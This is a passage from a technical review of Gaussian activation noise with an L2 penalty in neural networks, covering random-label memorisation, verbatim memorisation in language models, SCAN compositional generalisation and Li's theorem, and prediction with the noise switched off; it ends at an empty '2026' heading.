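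Neither study trained networks on random labels with σ near 0.6, and the result is hard to predict. Networks take longer to begin fitting random labels than random images, which suggests that less noise might be enough to stop them fitting the labels. But a network needs much of the same detail to classify photographs correctly as to recognise individual ones, so the noise might also do more damage to real learning.

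### Limits on information and random labels

A penalty on the information in the weights separates random from real labels more sharply. Achille and Soatto added β times an upper bound on I(w; D) to the cross-entropy loss. Memorising a random label from ten classes lowers the cross-entropy by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and requires storing the same amount of information in the weights. Memorising therefore lowers the total loss only when β is below 1, regardless of the number of photographs.

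Their experiments came close to this prediction. On random CIFAR-10 labels, a small AlexNet switched abruptly near β = 1 from fitting the labels to not fitting them, for training sets of various sizes. Two other architectures switched at similar values. With β fixed at 0.1 and 30,000 photographs, the weights needed about 3 nats more per photograph for random labels than for true ones, somewhat more than the theoretical 2.30.

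With true labels, the networks still fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1, because the regularities they have to store don't grow with the number of photographs. The norm penalty on h does not separate the two cases this way, since an encoder that looks up stored labels can incur the same penalty as one that recognises horses.

Limits on the representation have nevertheless stopped networks from fitting random labels. In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) assigned fixed random labels to the images in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. He compared ordinary networks with VIB networks and with networks that had a conditional entropy bottleneck, which penalises only the information that h carries beyond the label. A setting ρ, from 0 to 7, controlled the bottleneck, with lower values making it tighter. The ordinary networks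 began to memorise the random labels after about 40 epochs, while networks with either bottleneck and ρ below 6 did not learn them in 100 epochs. With the true labels, both bottlenecks could improve on the ordinary network's test accuracy.

The limit on bits cannot fully explain this, because the conditional bottleneck would not penalise an encoder that memorised each picture's random label and passed on only that label. Timing is a more likely explanation. For roughly the first 40 epochs, no detail of the pictures helps to predict random labels, so the bottleneck has time to remove the details before the network can learn to use them. With real labels, some details are useful almost immediately, so the bottleneck does not remove them.

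The norm penalty could work the same way, because it shrinks activations that don't help the prediction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, forty epochs of 400 steps would halve such an activation about 45 times. This explanation still needs testing. A simple test could be to switch on the bottleneck only after the network has begun to fit the random labels.

### Verbatim memorising in language models

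Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which can expose private data or infringe copyright. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) counts a passage as memorised if a model given the first k tokens (words or pieces of words) reproduces the next k exactly, where k is 16, 32 or 50.

Proposed remedies for memorisation rarely include activation noise. *ParaPO* (2025) lists differential privacy, which adds noise to training, along with removing repeated or sensitive text from the data and making a trained model unlearn selected passages. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that the probability of memorising a passage grows roughly with the logarithm of how often it appears in the training data, so it recommends removing duplicates. It also describes the Goldfish loss, which leaves out some tokens during training so that the model never learns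 a passage in full. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* removes attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens, and *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) changes activations at inference.

The closest test of a noisy representation is *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). It inserts a noisy bottleneck into already trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, just before they predict the next token, and trains only that bottleneck. The idea is that reproducing a passage exactly depends on fine detail about individual tokens, which the noise should blur while preserving the meaning and grammar needed for ordinary prediction.

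Unlike adding noise while a model first learns, this design leaves the original weights unchanged. Any text they store remains there, and anyone with access to the weights could remove the block. The block also contains attention and feed-forward layers, so testing the whole block does not isolate the effect of the noise.

The position of the bottleneck is also a problem. Choosing one of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens takes at most 17 bits, whether the model recalls the token from a stored passage or infers it from the grammar, so a limit on bits at this point does not directly discourage recall. A limit in an earlier layer might prevent the model from recognising which passage it is in, since picking out one passage among a billion takes about 30 bits. But a limit that tight would probably also harm ordinary prediction, which depends on the details of the preceding text too.

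Evidence for fixed Gaussian noise with a norm penalty is even scarcer. The random-data experiments all use small image classifiers, and their results may not carry over to models trained on billions of passages, many of them only once.

### Slower fitting, lower capacity and better results

A network that has not fitted random data after 100 epochs may be unable to fit it, or may just need more time. Arpit and colleagues wrote that regularisers limit "the speed of memorization". *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) likewise argues that dropout, weight decay and data augmentation only slow down the memorisation of wrong labels, and proves that networks can't memorise them if their weights contain little information about the labels.

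In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017), networks trained with ordinary dropout fitted random labels, but networks trained with sparse variational dropout, which learns how much noise to add to each weight, did not. However, a network trained with sparse variational dropout could fit the random labels if training started from a network that had already fitted them. It therefore had enough capacity to store the labels, but training from a random start had failed to find a solution that did so.

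The same check would be useful for activation noise. One could train a network on random images without noise, raise σ to 0.6 and continue training, then measure accuracy with the noise off. If the network forgot the images, the noise would be limiting what it can store. The original experiments can't show whether this happens, partly because the learning rate fell by 5% every epoch. After 100 epochs it was about 0.6% of its starting value, so a network that learned slowly had little chance to catch up.

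Less memorising also doesn't guarantee better results on new data. Tsvetkov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on photographs with added uniform noise or random black and white pixels. Among the ReLU networks, the one trained without internal noise did best. Sigmoid networks improved slightly with internal noise in some conditions, particularly with the narrow first layer. The follow-up found little benefit on unfamiliar kinds of images.

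The benefit is clearest when many labels are wrong. *On information captured by neural networks* describes an experiment on handwritten digits in which each label is changed to a random incorrect one with probability 0.8. A network that always recognises the true digit agrees with only 20% of these training labels. When training prevented the weights from storing information about the wrong labels, training accuracy was 20%, and the network did well on correctly labelled new digits. Using a smaller network does not always help, however. Arpit and colleagues found that on digits with noise in the training data, the best validation accuracy required more hidden units than on clean data. They suspect that a larger network can store the bad examples without disturbing what it learns from the good ones.

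In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training photograph an extra random label and trained a small classifier to predict it from the network's last representation. The network learned only the true ImageNet labels, yet the small classifier got about 70% of the random labels right, so the representation contained enough detail to recognise many individual photographs. They then penalised the network whenever the small classifier succeeded.

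With this penalty, accuracy on the random labels fell to chance and test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. The same penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with far fewer photographs in each. The benefit also disappeared on smaller subsets of ImageNet. The penalty on the last layer also moved some of the memorising to earlier layers. Penalising every layer prevented this but did not improve test accuracy.

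Becker and colleagues suggest that the number of examples explains the difference. With many photographs of a class, a network that cannot memorise has to learn what they have in common. With only a few, the features they share may be accidental, and a new photograph may resemble one remembered example more than the class as a whole. In a version of ImageNet where some classes have very few photographs, networks that could not memorise no longer recognised those classes.

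## Does it help networks recombine familiar parts?

Someone who knows the words "jump" and "twice" can follow the instruction "jump twice" without having heard it before. This is compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Li and colleagues introduced the pairing of activation noise and an L2 penalty to help networks do this, and the method has had its most striking results on this problem.

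### The SCAN commands

SCAN, which Lake and Baroni published in 2018, is a collection of 20,910 short commands built from 13 English words, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Run twice" becomes RUN RUN, and "jump twice after look" becomes LOOK JUMP JUMP. An answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence is right.

In the Jump test, the training set contains every command without the word "jump", and the command "jump" on its own, repeated until it makes up a tenth of the examples. The test set contains the 7,706 commands that combine "jump" with other words. The TurnLeft test does the same with "turn left".

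A network can fit the Jump training set perfectly with the rule that commands of more than one word never produce the action JUMP, but this rule gives the wrong answer to every test command. The best earlier network in Li and colleagues' comparison got 14.0% of the Jump commands right, and several others got less than 3%.

### Two embeddings for each word

Li and colleagues start from the observation that a command contains two kinds of information: which actions to perform (X₁) and in what order (X₂). If the action types Y₁ depend only on X₁, and their order Y₂ only on X₂, then

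P(Y₁, Y₂ | X₁, X₂) = P(Y₁ | X₁) · P(Y₂ | X₂)

A network that gets each factor right should also get their product right, even for a pair (X₁, X₂) that never occurred in training.

To separate the two, the network looks up two vectors for every word, each with eight elements. The primitive embedding determines which action to output, and the function embedding determines the order. The program adds Gaussian noise to both during training. For each output step, a recurrent network uses the noisy function embeddings of the whole command to produce an attention map, a set of weights over the words that add up to 1. The network uses these weights to average the noisy primitive embeddings, and a single layer turns the average into an action.

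For "jump twice after look", the attention should fall on the fourth word, then twice on the first, and finally on a marker for the end of the command. "Run twice after look" needs the same attention maps. Li and colleagues also withhold the previous output from the recurrent network, because it would reveal which actions the command contains.

This design ensures that an action comes from the primitive embeddings, but the attention may still depend on which action word is in the input. Eight numbers are more than enough to identify each of 13 words, so the recurrent network can still treat "jump" and "run" differently. The noise and the penalty should remove that difference, since it doesn't help predict the order.

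*The Coverage Principle* (2025) suggests why the two embeddings are needed as well. It argues that ordinary Transformers generalise by exchanging fragments that gave identical results in every context they shared in training. "Jump" and "run" share one context, the one-word command, where they give different results, JUMP and RUN, so training gives an ordinary network no basis for exchanging them. But in the part of the network that only chooses positions, the two words give the same result, because both commands require attention to the first word and then to the end marker.

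### Settings and results

In the main tests, with σ = 1 and λ = 0.01, Li and colleagues ran each experiment five times with different random seeds, training the network for 10,000 steps of 64 commands each. The network got 98.8% of the Jump commands right, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. On TurnLeft it got 99.7%, compared with 92.0% for the best earlier network. TurnLeft is easier because "turn" and "left" each occur in other training commands, such as "turn right" and "run left".

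Every SCAN word carries information about either an action or order. Li and colleagues therefore made a variant in which adjectives carry both. The network has to rearrange "push blue metal small cube" into PUSH CUBE SMALL BLUE METAL, so it must represent both that "metal" is a material and which material it is. The word "rubber" occurs in only one arrangement in training. The network got every test command right, while a standard recurrent network got 2.1% right.

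Two smaller experiments show the limits of this ability. One used a task from a study of people, with 14 training examples in an invented language and 10 test items. On the eight items that put a known word into a new place, the network averaged 95.0% and people averaged 82.8%. Over all ten items, the network averaged 76.0% and people averaged 84.3%. Both of the network's averages equal 7.6 correct items, so it must have failed the other two items, which required a new sentence structure, in every run.

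The other experiment, on translation into French, had only eight test sentences. The regularized network matched the reference translation on five, and an ordinary network matched it on one. The regularized network's other three translations were also correct, differing from the reference only in whether "you" was "tu" or "vous".

Li and colleagues don't specify whether they square the norm in the penalty, or whether they add or average over words and dimensions, but the translation experiment helps narrow this down. They set both σ and λ to 1 for translation. If the penalty were a sum of squares, λσ² would be twice the ceiling of ½ derived earlier, and the best solution would set every embedding to zero. The network translated well, so the penalty was probably weaker, perhaps because it was an average or an unsquared norm. The penalty of 0.02 per nat calculated earlier for the main settings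 assumes a sum of squares, so it may be too high. In a later paper, Li uses the squared norm explicitly.

### Removing the noise and the penalty

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version of the network | Jump (%) | TurnLeft (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.8 ± 1.4 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| No noise or penalty on the primitive embedding | 79.8 ± 11.3 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
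| No noise or penalty on the function embedding | 29.5 ± 36.3 | 99.6 ± 1.0 |
| No noise or penalty on either | 14.1 ± 23.2 | 64.0 ± 40.0 |
| One embedding for both purposes | 63.4 ± 36.3 | 55.7 ± 31.5 |
| Recurrent network receives the previous output | 68.8 ± 15.0 | 50.3 ± 48.8 |

On Jump, regularising the function embedding matters most. Without it, training adjusts the function embedding of "jump" only until the one-word command works. The embedding can remain far from those of "run" and "walk", in a region where the recurrent network has not been trained on "twice" or "after".

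The large standard deviations show that the outcome then depends on luck. Five scores with a mean of 29.5% and a standard deviation of 36.3 must include at least one of 65% or more. Even with no noise or penalty on either embedding, at least one run must have reached 44%. Li acknowledged in 2021 that networks occasionally learn to generalise this way without the regulariser, and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. With only five runs per version, the difference between 29.5% and 14.1% means little, but the gap between either figure and 98.8% is hard to explain by chance.

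All of these versions remove both the noise and the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what either would do alone. According to the capacity argument, neither would limit information without the other, but each might help in a different way. The penalty could draw the function embeddings of "jump" and "run" closer together, and the noise could train the recurrent network to respond in the same way to nearby embeddings. Two more versions, one with only the noise and one with only the penalty, would have tested the central claim about the method.

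### A similar network without the regulariser

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, collected results for many networks on SCAN and added their own. One network, built by Russin and colleagues in 2019, has almost the same design as Li and colleagues' but no noise or L2 penalty on its embeddings. It averaged 91.0% on Jump, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points. One complete failure in every eleven runs, with the others perfect, would give roughly these figures.

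Furrer and colleagues therefore describe the regulariser as important for reducing variance. Other details also matter a lot. Two networks with separate embeddings and no regulariser averaged 14.1% and 91.0% on the same test, a difference almost as large as the effect in Li and colleagues' ablation.

The table compares these two designs with an ordinary Transformer and with the largest version of T5, a Google language model trained on a large amount of text and then on SCAN. All the figures come from Furrer and colleagues' summary.

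| Test (% correct) | Transformer | Russin's network | Li's network | T5, 11 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 1.0 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 |
| TurnLeft | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 87.9 |
| Right | 92.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 91.1 |
| Opposite right | 3.0 | 10.5 | 89.3 | 99.1 |
| Around right | 53.3 | 28.9 | 83.2 | 49.2 |
| Longer sequences | 0.0 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| SCAN, maximum divergence | 0.9 | – | 2.0 | 9.1 |
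| CFQ, maximum divergence | 17.8 | – | 7.1 | 40.9 |

The success on TurnLeft is poor evidence for the regulariser, because an ordinary Transformer does equally well. The strongest evidence for it is "opposite right", where the training set has no command that combines an action with these two words ("jump opposite right" becomes RTURN RTURN JUMP). Li's network scored 89.3% (with a spread of 5.5 points) and Russin's scored 10.5% (with a spread of 8.8). The advantage on "around right" is also large, but Li and colleagues changed their settings for that test, using embeddings of 128 elements instead of eight, with σ and λ both at 0.1. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the noise and the penalty, since the two networks differ in other ways.

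### Harder tests

Most of SCAN's original tests withhold combinations with a particular word or phrase from training, while another requires longer action sequences than any in training. The ranking of networks changes from one test to another. In 2020, Keysers and colleagues proposed a more systematic method. They recorded which grammar rules produced each example, then divided the examples so that individual rules were about equally common in training and test, but the combinations of rules were as different as possible. They called this a maximum compound divergence split.

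They also created CFQ, a larger collection of English questions with matching database queries. One question is "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?", where M0 to M3 stand for names. The correct query contains four statements, one for each pairing of a director with a film, so replacing one word with another isn't enough to produce it.

Furrer and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' network on these splits. On SCAN it scored 2.0%, below a recurrent network with attention (6.1%) but no worse than the Transformers (0.9% to 1.6%). On CFQ it scored 7.1%, below all the general-purpose networks (14.9% to 20.8%). Its gap to the general-purpose networks was even clearer when the combinations in training and test differed only moderately. Furrer and colleagues conclude that the design works poorly when the way parts combine changes, and can even do harm.

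The failure may come from the architecture rather than the noise. The network can output only symbols that correspond to a word in the input, so Furrer and colleagues had to add the fixed vocabulary of the query language to the start of every question. They also enlarged the primitive embedding from 8 elements to 512 and the function embedding to 256, but list no change to the noise or the penalty. They did not test the same network without its regulariser on CFQ, or an ordinary network with noise and a penalty added. The result rules out the complete design as a general solution, but does not show whether the regulariser helped or hurt.

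### Pretrained language models

A pretrained network can solve the Jump test without noise, an L2 penalty or a special architecture. A small version of T5 got 1.4% of the commands right when it started from random weights and 84.1% when it started from pretrained weights. The next larger version, also pretrained, got 99.5%.

Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining places similar words close together in representation space, so a network can treat "jump" like "run" from the start. The noise and the penalty should produce much the same arrangement, but pretraining derives it from how people use the words. Pretraining also helps on CFQ, where the regulariser does not. T5 reached 40.9% on it, and 42.1% when the researchers simplified the format of the queries.

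T5 dates from 2019, and current language models are far more capable, so they could score higher than this. But SCAN and CFQ have been public for years, so a high score from a current model would be hard to interpret unless its developers had kept the commands and answers out of its training text.

### A theorem about minimal representations

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, Li asks when a network that fits its training data is certain to handle new combinations correctly. The theorem treats both the task and the network as a series of components, each of which turns some input values into one output value. The task must have a correct decomposition in which every input that a component receives in the test also occurs in training, so only the combination as a whole may be new.

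Write z for an intermediate value in the task and h for the corresponding representation in the network. The theorem has three conditions:

- Structural alignment: the network's components have the same connections as the task's.
- An unambiguous representation: training examples with the same h always have the same z.
- A minimal representation: h takes no more distinct values on the training set than z does.

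The last two conditions make h and z correspond one to one on the training data. The proof then follows a test example through the network from the input. Each component receives a combination of values it also received in training, so its output also occurred in training. The final prediction must therefore equal a correct training prediction.

Li's worked example has three binary inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The task is to compute z = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and then y = z ⊕ x₃, where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The network is trained on six of the eight possible input combinations and is never given z.

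| x₁x₂x₃ | z | y | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | training |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | training |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | training |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | training |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | test |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | test |

For structural alignment, an encoder computes h from x₁ and x₂ alone, and a decoder computes y from h and x₃. Write h₁₀ for the representation when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and so on. The training inputs 001 and 101 have the same x₃ but different target outputs, so h₀₀ and h₁₀ must differ. Likewise, h₁₁ must differ from both h₀₁ and h₁₀, and h₀₀ from h₀₁. If h has only two values, then h₁₀ = h₀₁ and h₁₁ = h₀₀.

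The decoder therefore receives the same values for the test input 100 as for the training input 010, so it correctly outputs 1. It receives the same values for the test input 110 as for 000, so it correctly outputs 0.

If h instead has four values, the network can still fit the training set. But the decoder never receives h₁₀ together with x₃ = 0 during training, so the training data don't determine its output for that pair.

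### Removing one condition at a time

Li trained this network with a noise variance of 0.01, which is σ = 0.1, and λ = 0.01, and applied both to every layer of the encoder. In 25 runs, the network always got both test inputs right. Li then broke each condition in turn, and in each case the network still fitted its training data but got both test inputs wrong in all 25 runs:

| Version | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
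|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No structural alignment | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous representation | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| No noise or penalty | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The accuracy is zero, rather than the 0.5 that random guessing would give, because changing any single input bit reverses the answer to XOR. For example, the closest training inputs to 100 are 000 and 101, whose answer is 0, while the answer for 100 is 1. A network that gives a new input the same answer as its neighbours will therefore always be wrong here.

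To make the representation ambiguous, Li removed 001 and 011 from the training set. In the four remaining examples, y always equals x₂, so the encoder can copy x₂ into h. This two-valued h fits the training data but gives the wrong answer on both test examples. A tight limit on information doesn't help, because the shortcut takes as many bits as the correct solution. The training data have to rule out the shortcut, just as photographs of horses without the agency's watermark would.

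The results did not depend on a precise setting. Li tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for both the noise variance σ² and λ, in all nine combinations, and the complete network was always perfect even though the product λσ² varied ten-thousandfold. But the test set has only two inputs, and the ablation again removed the noise and the penalty together.

### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

Li checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof shows that a network generalises if it meets the three conditions, but not that training with noise and an L2 penalty produces a minimal representation.

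For that step, Li relies on the informal argument about channel capacity, whose weakness was discussed earlier. Li does prove that a representation with the lowest possible entropy is minimal, meaning that no two values of h stand for the same z. If two did, merging them would lower the entropy of h. The proof does not establish whether gradient descent finds that minimum.

The theorem also states that the three conditions are necessary, but this claim is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that a network can provably generalise only if each of its components has already received every input it receives in the test. Li can then use the successful network itself as the correct decomposition of the task, which makes the network aligned with itself and its representation minimal compared with itself. This doesn't show that a successful network must have merged representations that an outside observer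 would consider redundant.

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The Spurious Composition Problem*, propose a different necessary and sufficient condition, which concerns how much information the representation of one part contains about the other parts that occurred with it in training. This condition is closer to the aim of separate embeddings than a limit on the total number of bits is, because such a limit applies equally to information about a word and information about its neighbours.

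### Does "jump" merge with "run"?

Li also applied the theorem to the SCAN network. If both embeddings have the lowest possible entropy and the training predictions are correct, all four action words must have the same function embedding. The attention maps for "jump twice" are then identical to those for "run twice", and the network generalises. The proof assumes that attention always falls on a single word and that the function embeddings determine the length of the output. A computer program checked all the other ways of grouping the words.

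In the grouping with minimal entropy, "left", "right" and "around" share a function embedding with the four action words, and "twice" shares one with "turn" and "opposite". A linguist would not group the words this way, but fewer distinctions are enough because a word's role is usually clear from its position in the command.

However, noise and a penalty need not produce this grouping. The earlier argument for merging applies to inputs that contribute to the loss in the same way, as "run", "walk" and "look" do because they occur in the same training commands. "Jump" occurs only alone, so its function embedding only has to direct attention to the first word and then to the end marker. The training loss does not require it to match the embedding of "run".

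The embedding of "jump" may still end up close enough to that of "run", because the penalty draws all the embeddings towards the origin. The noise trains the recurrent network to handle a cloud of embeddings around that of "run". If "jump" falls within this cloud, the network will probably treat it as an action word, even though the two embeddings differ. The smoothing effect of the noise would then matter as much as any reduction in entropy.

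The XOR example shows that this can work. The pair 10 occurs in training only with x₃ = 1, while 01 occurs with both values of x₃, so their contributions to the loss differ too. Yet the complete network treated them alike in every run. For SCAN, one could measure the distance between the function embeddings of "jump" and "run" in units of σ and compare it across successful and failed runs.

In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) measure how accurately a small learned function can predict the representation of "jump twice" from that of "jump", and call the inaccuracy homomorphism error. Small Transformers with a larger error did worse on new combinations, and adding the error to the training loss improved accuracy modestly. An and Du also added noise by inserting meaningless words such as "foo" into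 the training commands, which lowered accuracy from about 47% to 42%. This result does not bear directly on Gaussian noise in the activations, for which nobody has yet reported the same measurement.

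## What happens when the noise is switched off at inference?

Li and colleagues trained their SCAN network with noise and tested it without any. This is puzzling if the noise helps by limiting information, because the capacity per dimension, ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²), grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Without noise, only arithmetic precision limits the trained network's capacity. Any benefit that remains must lie in the weights, which determine the codes the encoder produces and how the decoder responds to them.

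### What remains in the weights

If training has moved the code for every horse to +2.5σ and the code for every ship to −2.5σ, the codes stay there when the noise is switched off. The representation then takes two values and carries 1 bit, although nothing now prevents it from carrying more. The network is also slightly more accurate without the noise, which pushed just under 1% of the codes across zero.

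The representations of two horses rarely merge completely, so without noise h carries even the smallest remaining difference between them. The effect on the output depends on the decoder, which usually responds only weakly to differences much smaller than σ because training with noise favours smooth decoders.

With the noise off, even very small activations can be enough to recover stored labels. The network discussed earlier stored random labels of two kinds as activations of ±0.1σ. The best decoder for noisy codes at ±a computes the log-odds 2ah′/σ². With a = 0.1σ and the noise off, the log-odds are ±0.02, so the decoder gives the stored label a probability of 50.5%. A program that picks the more probable label reproduces all of the stored labels, while one that samples from these probabilities reproduces about half, no better than guessing.

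### Inputs that fall between the codes

A new photograph may have a code unlike any in training, such as zero, halfway between the horses and the ships. If the two classes are at ±2.5σ, the noise has carried some horses and as many ships close to zero during training, so the decoder has learned to give each class about 50% there. If they are at ±10σ, the noise almost never carries a code that far. The training data then do not determine the decoder's output at zero, and it may give either class a high probability. The norm penalty therefore helps at inference too, by keeping the codes close enough together for the noise to cover the space between them during training.

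Li expects the encoder to cause more trouble than the decoder. The decoder still works as long as each part of the representation has a value it had in training. But the encoder is an ordinary network and may produce the wrong code for an unfamiliar combination of parts. Li proposes training a second decoder to reconstruct the input from h, and storing some training examples or their codes. At inference, the encoder supplies an initial h, which an optimiser then adjusts to reconstruct the input well while staying close to the stored codes.

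Li argues that language tasks should need this correction less, because a word keeps much the same meaning and grammatical role from one sentence to the next. The SCAN network is an extreme case. It looks up its embeddings in a table, so "jump" has exactly the same vectors in a new command as in training.

### Three ways to predict

A network trained with noise can make a prediction in three ways:

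- One noisy pass uses a single draw of noise and gives g(h + σε), where g is the decoder.
- An average over many noisy passes uses fresh noise each time and approaches E[g(h + σε)].
- A clean pass uses no noise and gives g(h).

To compare the average with the clean pass, expand g to second order around h:

g(h + σε) ≈ g(h) + σ Σᵢ εᵢ ∂ᵢg(h) + (σ²/2) Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼg(h)

Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because each εᵢ has mean zero. In the last term, εᵢεⱼ averages to 1 if i = j and to 0 otherwise, so only the second derivatives ∂ᵢ²g remain:

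E[g(h + σε)] − g(h) ≈ (σ²/2) ∇²g(h)

The two predictions agree where g is linear. Elsewhere they differ in proportion to the curvature of g and the variance of the noise.

A decoder can compute the logit z, the log-odds of "horse", as a linear function of h with weights w, and convert it into the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Noise of size σ on h then becomes noise of size σ‖w‖ on z. The second derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is negative when p is above ½ and positive when it is below. Averaging p over the noise therefore gives a probability closer to 50% than the prediction without noise.

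Suppose a photograph's logit for "horse" has a mean of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 2. The clean pass gives "horse" a probability of 0.88, while the average over noisy passes is about 0.78. The second-order formula gives 0.72 for that average, because the noise is too strong for the approximation to be accurate. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula and the true average are both about 0.87.

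| Prediction | Probability of "horse" | How often it picks "ship" | Loss if a horse (nats) | Loss if a ship (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy pass | 0.78 on average | 16% of passes | 0.36 on average | 2.36 on average |
| Average over many passes | 0.78 | never | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| Clean pass | 0.88 | never | 0.13 | 2.13 |

For any label and any decoder, a single noisy pass has a higher expected loss than the averaged prediction, by Jensen's inequality, because −ln p is convex in p. Ordinary training with noise minimises this expected loss, which is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. No such inequality covers the clean pass, which in this example has the lowest loss of the three if the photograph shows a horse, but a higher loss than the averaged prediction if it shows a ship.

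### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 78% of the photographs it rates 78% likely to be horses are horses. In the logistic example, switching off the noise leaves the chosen class unchanged but raises its probability from 78% to 88%. Whether this improves calibration depends on the data. If 78% of the photographs with a mean logit of 2 are horses, the clean network is overconfident, and its average loss is 0.57 nats, compared with 0.53 when predictions are averaged over the noise. If 88% are horses, the averaged prediction is underconfident, and the clean network has the lower loss, 0.37 nats compared with 0.40.

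This kind of overconfidence is easy to correct in a linear decoder. Dividing the clean logit by 1.6 gives a probability of 0.78. The noise on the logit has the same size for every input, so one divisor, chosen on held-out photographs, works approximately for all inputs. In a deeper decoder, the size of the noise varies with the input, so a single divisor may improve some predictions and worsen others.

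The larger danger is an encoder that gives a new photograph the code of the wrong class. If the codes are at ±2.5σ and the decoder is the best one for them, a pass without noise gives log-odds of 12.5, or a confidence of 99.9996%, while the average over noisy passes has a confidence of about 99%. If the encoder misplaces 5% of new photographs, both methods misclassify the same 5%, but the loss on each mistake is 12.5 nats without noise and only 4.7 with averaging. Over all photographs, the average loss is about 0.63 nats without noise and 0.24 with averaging.

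### Several noise samples at test time or in training

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) classified handwritten digits with VIB, in which the network learns the size of its own noise for each input. They compared the error from one noisy pass with the error from an average over twelve. Averaging lowered the error at intermediate strengths of the bottleneck. When the bottleneck was weak, the learned noise shrank almost to zero, so averaging made little difference. The benefit also faded near the strength that gave the lowest error. Alemi and colleagues suggest that one might choose the strength by looking for this point on the training set, without a validation set, though they had not studied this extensively.

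Twelve samples were enough to get all the observed improvement in error rate. In the logistic example, the probability varies between single passes with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so an average over twelve still has a typical error of 7 points. That is accurate enough to choose the right side of 50% almost every time, but estimating the confidence precisely would take many more passes.

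Noh, You and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise*, draw S samples of noise for each training example and none at inference. They average the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct label across the samples and train on the logarithm of that average. Ordinary training is the case S = 1. They show that as S grows, this objective approaches the log-probability of the fully averaged prediction.

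The change affects how much each sample contributes to the weight update. If one sample gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the first sample's gradient counts nine times as much as the second's. Samples in which the noise has destroyed the relevant signal therefore have less influence.

Noh and colleagues used dropout rather than additive Gaussian noise in their experiments, though the argument covers both. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network had an error of 3.88% when trained with one noise sample, 3.58% with four and 3.55% with eight. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 19.12%, 18.01% and 17.63%. Training with one sample for four times as many steps raised the errors to 4.48% and 20.70%, so extra computation does not explain the improvement. They measured all of these errors with the noise off, so an objective meant for the prediction averaged over noise also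 improved the noise-free prediction.

### Normalisation layers that expect noise

Switching off the noise can do harm in a network that uses batch normalisation. During training, a batch normalisation layer rescales each activation to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a small batch of examples. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances, which it uses at inference. If the noise is added before the layer, the stored variance includes the noise's variance, so it is too large once the noise is off.

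For an activation with mean zero and power P, the stored variance is P + σ², but the variance at inference is P. The normalised activation therefore has variance P/(P + σ²) instead of 1. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, this is half the variance that the later layers received in training.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, studied the same mismatch with dropout. In some networks, switching from training mode to test mode without changing the weights made the network misclassify training images that it had classified correctly. They then ran the training images through the trained network with dropout off and replaced the stored means and variances, again leaving the weights unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, had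 already recommended updating the variances this way.

| CIFAR-100 error, dropout rate 0.5 just before a normalisation layer | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics | No dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet | 32.45% | 26.57% | 23.73% |
| DenseNet | 31.45% | 26.98% | 22.58% |

For DenseNet, the correction removed about half of the damage, so dropout at this rate and position was also harmful for other reasons. Li, Chen and colleagues also avoided the mismatch altogether by applying dropout only after the last normalisation layer. At a rate of 0.1, this gave DenseNet an error of 21.86%, slightly lower than without dropout.

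Layer normalisation stores no running averages, so switching off the noise has a different effect. It rescales its input to a variance of 1. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the signal accounts for half of that variance in training and all of it at inference. The signal reaching the later layers is therefore about 1.4 times as large at inference, which tends to make the predictions more confident.

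### Evidence from 2026

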